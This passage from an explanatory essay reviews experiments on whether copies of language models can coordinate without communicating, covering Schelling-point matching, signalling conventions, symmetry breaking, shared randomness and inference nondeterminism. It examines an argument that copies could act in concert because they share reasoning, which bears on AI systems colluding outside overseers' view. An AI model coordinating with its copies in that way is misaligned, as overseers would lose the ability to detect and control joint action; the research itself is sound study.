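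Sinishaw and colleagues could not separate habit from the other two routes, but Ballestero and colleagues designed their experiment to do so.

### Calculating the agreement rate

Suppose N runs of a model answer the same question, and m_r of them give the answer r. The agreement rate between two different runs, drawn at random, is then:

A = Σ m_r(m_r − 1) / N(N − 1)

The sum covers all the answers, and the ones are subtracted because no run can be paired with itself. If ten runs name a city, and six say Paris, three say London and one says Tokyo, then

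A = (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90 = 0.40.

For two different models, the agreement rate is the product of their shares for each answer, summed over all answers. If a second model answers Paris twice and Tokyo eight times, its agreement rate with the first is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20. In a game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the agreement rate is also the expected payoff.

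### Sixteen models and 301 people

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models 12 open questions, with answers such as a city, a colour, a disease, a letter of the alphabet or a positive number. The researchers didn't list possible answers because language models tend to favour options that come early in a list.

The questions came in three versions. In the first, the model only had to give a valid answer. In the second, the instructions promised a reward if another language model, choosing at the same time, gave the same answer. In the third, they promised a reward if the two models' answers differed. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version, each time in a fresh context, giving 28,800 answers in total. The researchers also recruited 301 people in the United States, each of whom answered all 12 questions in one version. Each person received $1 and could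 earn a $1 bonus.

| Pair | Agreement without a reward | Agreement when matching pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two copies of one model, average | 58% | 72% |
| Two different models, average | 37% | 53% |
| Two copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% |
| Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% |
| Two copies of DeepSeek's Llama 70B | 37% | 74% |
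| Two copies of DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 27% | 39% |

Copies matched far more often than people, but most of that agreement was already there without a reward. The reward raised the matching rate from 58% to 72% for copies and from 37% to 53% for pairs of different models, so copies led by about 20 percentage points with or without it. If copies had a special way to coordinate with each other, their lead should have grown when matching was rewarded.

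Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 matched less often when they were rewarded for matching. Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet would have matched 89 per cent of the time, instead of 79, if they had ignored the reward and given their usual answers. The wording may be partly responsible. Unlike the plain version, the instructions with a reward also told the model to think thoroughly, and two copies can diverge by chance in every extra sentence of reasoning. But thinking alone can't explain the general rise in matching, because the version that rewarded different answers also told the model to think thoroughly, and agreement between copies fell to 27 per cent.

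The answers give some idea of how the players matched. This table pools the answers from all 16 models and shows the most common one for five of the questions.

| Question | People, no reward | People, matching pays | Models, no reward | Models, matching pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Paris, 14% | New York, 50% | Tokyo, 45% | Paris, 53% |
| Letter | A, 42% | A, 73% | A, 27% | E, 50% |
| Month | April, 12% | November, 36% | January, 23% | January, 51% |
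| Positive number | 2, 20% | 2, 33% | 7, 37% | 1, 79% |
| Athlete | Michael Jordan, 25% | Michael Jordan, 28% | LeBron James, 68% | LeBron James, 37% |

Habit can't explain the models' switch from 7 to 1, because only 6 per cent of their answers were 1 when agreement wasn't rewarded. They seem to have selected 1 because a rule would single it out. By the formula, two answers drawn from the whole pool would match about 64 per cent of the time with the reward, up from about 26 per cent without it.

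For letters, the models split almost evenly between E, the most common letter in English text, and A, the first in the alphabet. When they tried to match on athletes, many answers moved from LeBron James to Lionel Messi and other stars, and the chance of a match in the pool fell from about 48 to 29 per cent. The people surveyed probably chose November because they took the survey on 24 November.

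Ballestero and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the models' written reasoning. Passages about focal points, or about what the other player would find obvious, were 68 points more common when the models were rewarded for matching. Agreement rose by only 14 points, partly because it was already high.

A smaller test, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, gave 75 short prompts to five models from different companies and rewarded identical answers. All five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Grok 4 said "Grok" when asked for an AI model. The published scores imply that an average pair matched on 43 per cent of the prompts. One reader objected that the models were showing a shared bias, not reasoning about each other. The experimenter replied with a passage in which Claude looked for a "schelling point answer", but conceded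 that the test lacked a baseline without rewards. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment included such a baseline, and different models agreed 37 per cent of the time without a reward, so shared bias and reasoning about other models may each explain some of the matches.

### The effect of temperature

Lowering the temperature should help copies match, because it concentrates probability on the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives three cities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two copies then choose the same city 46 per cent of the time. Halving the temperature raises this rate to 65 per cent, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 37 per cent.

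Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each model allowed. At the lowest temperature, copies agreed significantly more often in all three versions. At the highest, they agreed less often, but the drop was not statistically significant, and they still matched more often than people did.

### Telling a copy that it faces a copy

The instructions in the main experiment described the other player only as another language model. In a follow-up, Ballestero and colleagues told each model that it was playing an identical copy of itself. Agreement when matching was rewarded rose by 1.7 points (standard error 1.4), which is statistically indistinguishable from no change and makes an average gain of more than about 5 points unlikely. Describing the other player as a person made no significant difference either.

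The models used the information in their reasoning, but their success rate barely changed. They began to mention copies often, and they wrote much more about finding a focal point and less about guessing what the other player would favour.

This is a problem for the four-line argument, which depends on the copies knowing that they share their reasoning. The copies had 28 points left to gain on average, and giving them that knowledge gained almost none of those points. Having the same weights helped the copies, whether or not they had been told about it.

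Most of the test's questions have well-known answers that work with any partner, so knowing that the partner is a copy adds little. A better test would use questions on which one model has a strong habit that others lack. The test is also limited by its models, which are at least a year old. Still, Claude 4 Sonnet's results show that some copies could easily have used the knowledge that their partner was a copy, by giving the answer they would have given anyway.

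### Where people do better

Software agents often choose from a fixed list, as the depot agents do. Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people on such lists, using 28 questions and human answers from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to pick any option, guess another player's choice, or try to choose the same option as a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

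The scores below are agreement rates multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. With five options, a score of 2.5 means two players agree half the time.

| Players | Amsterdam, pick any | Amsterdam, match | Nottingham, pick any | Nottingham, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

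Each row for models pools answers from closely related models, not from copies of a single model. People began near chance and gained much more than the models did from trying to match. When Aharon and colleagues pooled these five models with two from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

The largest gaps between people and models came from questions where people share an obvious favourite. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option. Offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they got when they weren't trying to match. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and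 2000, most people chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

Aharon and colleagues ran both GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning didn't clearly improve results and sometimes worsened them. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option anyway. A common justification for this choice in the models' responses was that another language model would probably do the same.

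That is a sensible matching rule if both players see the same list. Here the order varied, and the instructions didn't mention it. Two depot agents whose contexts list the depots in different orders would always choose different depots under this rule, however long they reasoned. Longer reasoning also produces more possible rules, such as picking the prime number, and copies can only match if they settle on the same one.

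A hint about shared background worked better. The instructions placed both players in Amsterdam or Nottingham and asked for a choice based on what someone from there would like. With this hint, the Qwen models' matching score in Amsterdam rose from 1.92 to 2.80. On a Nottingham question about times of the week, the hint led models to choose Saturday night almost every time, as people had, but it did not lead them to choose Florida on a different question.

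Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with some conflict of interest, in which two players separately decide how to split the same discs between them. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Paired with recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B played much like a strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. The model and its human partner earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two people.

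### Settling on a code

Two agents who can communicate may still need to agree on what a signal means, which is also a matching game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game early and take a point or less.

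"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well, but only if both players use the same code. If q is the probability that they do, they earn an average of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 by signalling. Removing the wall guarantees them 10 − 5 = 5, so using the light is better only if q is above 0.75.

Copies did not reliably settle on one code. When GPT-5.2 played both roles in separate contexts, it averaged 4.50 points, less than the 5 that removing the wall guarantees. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and lost points in 53 per cent of games. As Alice, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Gemini 3 Pro had a fixed code, "light on means cat", and coordinated well with itself, but when it played with GPT-5.2, Bob took the light to mean a dog.

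Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a program that played both roles, then paired programs that the same model had written in separate runs. The table gives average scores.

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
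| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Separate runs of Gemini 3 Pro settled on a shared code, as did separate runs of GPT-5.2, but separate runs of Claude Opus 4.5 usually chose conflicting ones. The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so the exact scores mean little. No model did well with unfamiliar partners. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed but not what it was. Here, the models' reasoning shows what the conventions were. Some paired "cat" with "on" because each was the first item in its list. Others read off and on as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. A model working in German could reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically.

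A similar game had two symmetric codes, with cards labeled 1 and 2 and actions labeled A and C. Almost every program paired A with 1 and C with 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10. A second cue could prevent this kind of agreement. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others and a different lever had a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

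Hayler and colleagues also told models in Cat & Dog that they were playing an identical instance of themselves. Ballestero and colleagues had found almost no effect from similar information, but here the models did worse. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, had removed the wall in about 75 per cent of runs without this information. With it, that fell to about 5 per cent, and in the other runs the model turned on the light regardless of the animal. The models behaved as if a copy would share their code, but they didn't use a consistent one. One possible reason is that the model playing Alice reasons from a different context when it sees a cat than when it sees a dog, and in either case it can conclude that a lit bulb obviously means the animal it sees.

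With more reasoning effort, two newer models changed by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it in 74 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 6 to 11 per cent.

A shared instruction was more dependable. Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. When both prompts included this instruction, all 16 pairings of four models, including each model with itself, removed the wall and scored exactly 5. This lowered the scores of programs by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 that had scored about 10 when paired with programs by the same model. The depot game has no wall to remove, and both depots are equally arbitrary, so two copies that refused to rely on a convention would meet only half the time.

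## Choosing different options

The two search robots in the valley succeed only if they go in different directions, so whatever helps copies meet at a depot makes them fail here. If the model leans towards east, both robots go east, and any clever reason to go west will occur to both. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time when they gained by giving different answers. Sinishaw and colleagues tested several open models in games that reward different choices and measured scores far below zero, worse than choosing at random. Hayler and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already on the road have also had trouble breaking ties.

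### Identical machines stay identical

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed why identical machines cannot easily take different roles. She studied networks of processors that have to elect a leader, which means that exactly one of them must declare itself leader. Suppose the processors form a ring, run the same program, start in the same state and have no names. In each round, every processor sends messages to its neighbours, reads the messages it receives and updates its state. *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes on distributed computing, gives the proof as an induction on rounds:

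1. At the start, all the processors are in the same state.
2. If they are in the same state when a round begins, they send the same messages, so they also receive the same messages.
3. The same program, applied to the same state and the same messages, produces the same new state, so they are still alike when the round ends.

No round creates a difference between the processors, so if one declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment. *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique* describes a version closer to the robots' task, in which n identical processes must each pick a different number from 1 to n. This is impossible for the same reason.

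Angluin's result holds even when the processors can exchange unlimited messages, so a working radio would not by itself solve the robots' problem. Each would offer to search the east, hear the other's identical offer, switch to the west, and so on forever. The copies need some difference between them to make different choices, and exchanging messages cannot create one.

The argument has two exceptions. If the processors can flip coins, their flips will eventually differ. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) credits Angluin with this positive result too. But no fixed number of rounds guarantees a leader, because the flips could keep matching. If the processors have names, the one with the smallest name can become the leader.

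The muddy children all reason the same way, but they can act differently because they start with different information. When only Anne and Bill are muddy, they step forward without Cath because each of them sees one muddy face and she sees two. In the puzzle, two children in the same position never have to act differently. Suppose instead that all three were muddy and the father wanted exactly one of them to step forward. Each would see two muddy faces and hear the same answers, so they couldn't work out by logic alone which one should go. They would need to use some other difference between them, such as their ages.

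### The best that chance can do

Copies that choose at random can pick different targets by luck. With K targets, two copies are least likely to collide when each chooses every target with equal probability. They then pick different targets with probability 1 − 1/K, as in any differing game played at random.

For more copies, imagine adding them one at a time. The second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. With N copies, the chance that all of them choose different targets is

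(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that equal probabilities are also the best choice for any number of copies. No model, prompt or temperature can do better as long as the copies draw independently from the same probabilities.

| Copies | Targets | Best chance that all choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.875 |
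| 5 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 97 | 0.90 |

If five copies each choose a target uniformly at random, they need almost a hundred targets to have a 90% chance of all choosing different ones. Language models tend to do worse than this because they choose some options more often than others.

The limit is higher when the copies have different probabilities of choosing each target. But Yuan and colleagues show that success is certain only if no two copies can choose the same target. Each copy therefore needs information about which targets to avoid.

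### When randomness is necessary

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) studies teams of simulated agents that all use one trained policy. In its simplest test, the robots' game, a shared policy without randomness scored 0 and one that chose at random scored 0.5. With three players and three options, random choice succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Both random-choice results match the formula.

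Patil and colleagues then let the players communicate once. Each player broadcasts a string of k random bits. If all the strings differ, the players can rank them and each take the option that matches its rank. If two strings are the same, those two players still have identical information and will collide. The best possible chance of success is therefore the chance that all the strings differ, given by the same formula with 2ᵏ strings in place of K targets. For two players, this chance is 0.5 with one bit each and 0.999 with ten bits each.

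Isolated copies can't use this method, because each player must see the others' strings to rank them. A robot that draws 0.7 can't tell whether the other robot drew a higher number. If each robot goes east whenever its own number is above 0.5, they again succeed half the time.

Randomness is necessary only when nothing else distinguishes the players. In the paper's food-gathering simulation, the agents did as well without the random ranking as with it. They stood in different places and saw food in different directions, so the same policy already sent them different ways.

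Similar agents can even do worse than agents that choose by flipping coins. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide repeatedly whether to draw on a resource that could serve only one or two of them at once. Smaller models overloaded it in 53.8 per cent of rounds and larger ones in 72.5 per cent. Agents flipping suitably weighted coins would have overloaded it in 26 to 31 per cent. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to the agents reasoning similarly about the same history. But the agents were not told that the others were language models, they had been given various personalities, and they earned points for themselves, so we can't tell from this experiment whether similarity or self-interest caused the overloads.

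### Labels and predictions

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of getting copies to choose different options. Two copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B saw the same eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and had ten steps to take them all. At each step, both copies chose a target simultaneously. They took a light target only if exactly one of them chose it, and a heavy target only if both did. Some scenes contained only light targets, some only heavy ones, and some four of each. In the instructions, the researchers named one copy Leader and the other Follower, and said that the two reason in exactly the same way.

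At temperature 0, the copies never cleared a table of light balls, either without labels or with labels alone. Telling a copy that it is the Leader doesn't tell it which balls belong to the Leader. Both copies chose the most obvious ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

Predicting the partner helped only a little. Two copies that make the same prediction also switch to the same ball, like the robots that both abandon east for west. With light targets, the copies predicted each other correctly only about 30 per cent of the time, and seeing each other's earlier choices did not improve this. With heavy targets, the simplest prediction method was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but copies that made no predictions already succeeded in 96.7 per cent of trials, and prediction reduced their success rate to 86.7 per cent. When several balls were equally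 obvious, each copy's guess about the other could also vary by chance.

### One division of labour

In Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, each copy uses what both can see to decide whether the work is already divided between the roles, and whether each target needs both copies together, only one of them, or one after the other. The copy then plans for the whole team and carries out the part assigned to its label. In one scene with heavy and light balls, both copies began with the red ball, the first heavy one in the list. Once only light balls remained, the Leader took the first of those, and the same plan assigned the Follower a different one.

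The table shows how often each method took all eight targets within ten steps.

| Method | Light targets | Heavy targets | Both kinds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Take the option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
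| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The third method is the instruction that made Hayler and colleagues' models reliably remove the wall in Cat & Dog. When the copies had to choose different options, they had no safe fallback, and the instruction left them reluctant to commit to any target.

Theory of Scene still needs the labels when targets are light. With identical descriptions at temperature 0, the copies succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. Calling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7 per cent, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100 per cent. Without labels, raising the temperature to 0.7 increased success to only 12.7 per cent. With heavy targets, the copies succeeded every time, with or without labels.

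Random choice would have done almost as well on light targets, which makes that score less impressive. Two agents that pick at random from the remaining targets choose different ones with probability 7/8 when eight are left, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2. They need four successes in ten steps, so they finish about 98 per cent of the time. Random choice would do poorly with heavy targets, since two random picks from eight agree only one time in eight. The main achievement of Theory of Scene is that the copies can switch between choosing the same target and choosing different ones.

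The copies were also isolated only at the first step. After that, each could see which targets were left and what the other had chosen. Hiding the other's choices made no significant difference, but each copy could still tell from the remaining targets whether the last attempt had worked, and this let the copies recover from a collision.

The prompt also supplies much of the solution. It tells both copies to put the targets in a standard order, converge on the first one that needs them both, and divide the others by role. The copies have to apply this rule to each new scene, but both have it in their instructions, as with the alphabetical rule for the depots. The rule worked just as well when the partner ran on a different model, with average success of 98 to 100 per cent. So the shared rule helped the copies more than their shared weights did.

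An accidental difference in the order of the list can easily help or harm coordination. When one copy saw the targets in reverse order, the success rate of copies that took the most useful action rose from 40.7 to 94.7 per cent with light targets, because each started from a different end. With heavy targets, it fell from 96.7 per cent to zero. Under Theory of Scene, the success rate stayed at 99.3 per cent with light targets and fell only to 93.3 per cent with heavy ones, because the copies often sorted the names alphabetically instead of relying on the list.

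### Dice that everyone shares

A copy needs a source of randomness to choose at random, and a model that reasons before answering may look for one in its context. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests what happens when several copies find the same source.

In their main task, four copies of a model separately decided whether to participate. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participated, so the group did best when f was close to 1/3. The instructions didn't ask the copies to choose randomly, but they included a 32-character identifier made of digits and letters, the kind software uses to label records.

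GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the identifier to randomize their choice. They read it as a number and tended to participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each copy had its own random identifier, the average loss was between 0.04 and 0.05, slightly below the 0.056 expected from four independent draws with probability one-third.

When all four copies had the same identifier, either all four participated or none did in 91 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88 per cent of Gemini's, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance. The average loss rose to about 0.2. Each copy still participated at a reasonable rate, so testing a single copy would not have revealed the problem.

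Different identifiers can share the part that determines a copy's choice. One common type begins with the time of its creation. Read as a number, an identifier of this type from September 2026 is only about 1/157 of the way up the range, well inside the lowest third. Four copies with different identifiers from the same millisecond therefore nearly all participated, and the loss rose to between 0.37 and 0.39.

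Ezaki and colleagues then told each copy to participate at random with probability one-third, independently of the others. But telling a model to be random doesn't give it a source of randomness. With a shared identifier, 61 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69 per cent of Gemini's were still unanimous. With no identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated in 3 per cent of its answers and Gemini in none.

Giving each copy a private random number solved the problem. In all 768 answers, the three models tested participated exactly when the number was below one-third. When each copy had both its own identifier and a shared one, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini relied on their own. The exact rules may not carry over to other prompts or models, because the tests used single decisions with invented inputs, and 21 of the 89 predictions the researchers fixed in advance failed.

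*The Same Dice*, a small test on the website Artificial Wasteland, shows the same thing with a larger group. Instances of Claude built the site and ran the test, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. They put the same questions to groups of forty fresh copies of one Claude model. When asked only for a whole number from 1 to 100, all forty copies said 37. Other groups had to give a number that few of the other copies would choose.

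| What each copy received | Most common answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request for an uncommon answer | 60 (18 copies), 76 (5) | 14 |
| A warning that their surroundings were shared | 58 (9), 86 (9), 61 (6) | 14 |
| A private token | None from more than 2 | 32 |
| A name | None from more than 3 | 35 |
| A shuffled list | None from more than 3 | 31 |
| Permission to use tools | None from more than 4 | 33 |

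Forty rolls of a hundred-sided die would give about 33 different numbers on average. The eighteen copies that answered 60 had each found a session identifier in their environment and converted it to a number by hand, but they all had the same identifier. The warning made the copies avoid the obvious calculation, and many then converged again on a less obvious one.

The copies also had to choose one of the project's real programmes of work. With no instruction to differ, all forty picked the same one. One copy explained that it could finish and check that work in a single night, which was a good reason but applied equally to the other thirty-nine.

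### Which differences are enough

A token, a name, a shuffled list or a random-number tool can lead copies to choose different options, even if no copy knows what the others received. But each copy is still choosing at random on its own, so the limit on independent choice applies. Two robots that each pick a side of the valley at random, with equal odds, will search the same side half the time.

To do better, the copies need a difference that they all know about and a shared rule for using it. A serial number alone is not enough, because a robot with the number 4711 can't follow the rule "the lower number goes east" unless it also knows the other robot's number. With a public index, the copies don't need to know which other numbers are in use. If five copies have different numbers from 1 to 10 and there are ten targets, each can take the target with its own number, and they will never collide.

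A rule for using the index matters as much as the index itself. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered four copies of GPT-6 Sol from 1 to 4 without saying what the numbers were for, the copies participated in 92, 2, 100 and 34 per cent of groups, respectively. The copies behaved differently, but on average 57 per cent of them participated, compared with a target of a third.

| What distinguishes the copies | Two copies, two options | Five copies, ten options |
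|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no randomness | 0 | 0 |
| Private randomness | At most 0.50 | At most 0.30 |
| A public index without a rule | Depends on the model's habits | Depends on the model's habits |
| A public index with a shared rule | 1 | 1 |

Copies in separate deployments will often already have suitable labels, such as "manufacturer" and "haulier". The robots could use the letters A and B, as long as both contexts include the letters and the same rule for matching robots to sides of the valley in alphabetical order. Robot A then goes east and robot B goes west.

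## How alike two copies are in use

Robots A and B will divide the valley correctly only if both copies apply the alphabetical rule in the same way. The four-line argument begins with a similar assumption, that all copies share their reasoning. They certainly share the function that turns a context into probabilities, but separate deployments usually give that function different contexts, and even the same context can lead to different actions.

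### What differs between deployments

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent's state as its user's goal, the conversation so far, its memory, its tools and the condition of the outside world. Software builds a context from this state, the model generates text, and more software converts the text into an action. The result of the action becomes part of the state. The two depot agents could diverge at any point in this loop.

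| Difference | Example in the depot case |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Only the haulier's instructions mention saving fuel |
| User | A clerk at the manufacturer has complained about South |
| Tools | Only one agent can look up the traffic |
| Memory | One agent has notes on an earlier missed delivery |
| Length of conversation | One agent has just started, while the other has days of messages in its context |
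| Surrounding software | One firm's software blocks an order for North, and the agent has to choose again |
| Sampling | The agents draw different tokens from the same probabilities |
| Model version | One firm has not installed the latest update |
| Fine-tuning | The haulier has trained the model further on its own records |

In the last two cases the agents have different weights, so they are not copies, even if both firms bought a product with the same name.

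Two copies with different contexts can meet less often than two agents who choose by tossing coins. Suppose the model chooses North with probability 0.9 in the manufacturer's context and 0.3 in the haulier's. The agents then meet 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34 per cent of the time. If both had the manufacturer's context, they would meet 82 per cent of the time.

Anthropic expects agents to conform less outside the laboratory than its 30 agents did when they so often chose the same branch name. One reason is that their contexts will vary, and another is that they presumably won't all be Claude models. But when many agents face the same situation, Anthropic still expects them to behave much more alike than people would.

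### The same context, run twice

Runs of the same model on the same question can differ by chance alone. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required facts from several documents, at a temperature of 0.7. The agents could search for documents, read them and answer. Ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B.

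Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured an agent's choice of tools separately from the details it gave them, such as a date or a search phrase. Six models each ran 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of runs scored 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details. Their final replies matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time. The score for details was 0.72 when the request was clear and 0.52 when it was ambiguous.

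Yagubyan considers the variation in details harmless because it did not predict whether an agent completed its task. But it could cause two agents to fail when they have to match. Both depot agents would probably use the right tool to book a delivery, but the depot's name is one of the details that could differ. The request is also deliberately ambiguous, since nothing in it favours North or South.

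### Differences at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same context should produce the same text. In practice it often does not, because computers round when they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its parts are added. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it rounds away the 0.1 after the addition. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token from a very large number of sums, and a different order can change the last digits of the scores. When the two best tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher.

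In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the changes in the order of addition to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums. A copy's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel processors for finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but the researchers repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

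Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Two runs drawn at random agreed at that token 98.4 per cent of the time but gave the same complete answer less than 8 per cent of the time.

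When the researchers made the order of the sums independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the system down, and in a test with a smaller model, a set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the method the same month. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that the method still suits busy servers poorly, and that this may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Two firms' agents would therefore probably run without it. They may also use different hardware, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites measurements in which models' answers also changed with the number and type of chips and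 the precision of the arithmetic.

Later experiments measured how often batching changes a model's output. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that a small Qwen model's most likely token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19 per cent) when it processed a text in a batch of 32 instead of alone. At that rate, if changes occurred independently at each token, more than half of all 400-token texts would be altered. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), running a prompt in a batch of four changed 69 per cent of outputs within 128 tokens, while rerunning a prompt on its own changed none.

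Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changes when the computer stored numbers with about twice as many bits, which roughly doubles the memory and computing needed. They also trained models to favour their first choice more clearly. On school mathematics problems, this cut the share of diverging texts from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent but made 1.3 to 2.9 per cent more of the answers wrong.

Whether these changes affect the choice of depot depends on how strongly the model prefers one. All 62 changes occurred where the scores of the two best tokens differed by less than 0.05. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. If a model gives North 0.7 and South 0.3, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and two copies that answered at once would both answer North. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the difference is only 0.04, and the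 copies could give different answers. They could also give different answers if they wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning first, since one early change can lead to a different argument.

Copies that reason differently can still make the same choices, though. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) argues that systems built from several copies of a model should aim for compatible decisions and let the wording vary. Its design achieves this with a shared record of evidence and with checks among the copies, but isolated copies have neither.

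### A hundred copies

Small differences matter more as the number of copies grows. If each of n copies independently takes the expected action with probability p, all of them take it with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, two copies both take it 98 per cent of the time, all of ten copies do so 90 per cent of the time, and all of a hundred do so 37 per cent of the time. For all of a hundred copies to take it 99 times in 100, each must fail no more than about once in 10,000.

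Many tasks do not need every agent to take part. Suppose a hundred agents control heating systems in different buildings, and the grid avoids a blackout if more than half of them reduce their demand at six o'clock. No agent has to count the others, because the grid responds to total demand.

| Chance that each copy acts | All 100 act | At least 95 act | At least 51 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
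| 0.90 | 0.003% | 6% | Almost 100% |
| 0.60 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 97% |
| 0.40 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 2% |

A majority rule compensates for much of the unreliability of individual copies, as long as each copy is more likely than not to act. If each copy's chance of acting is below one-half, adding more copies makes failure more likely.

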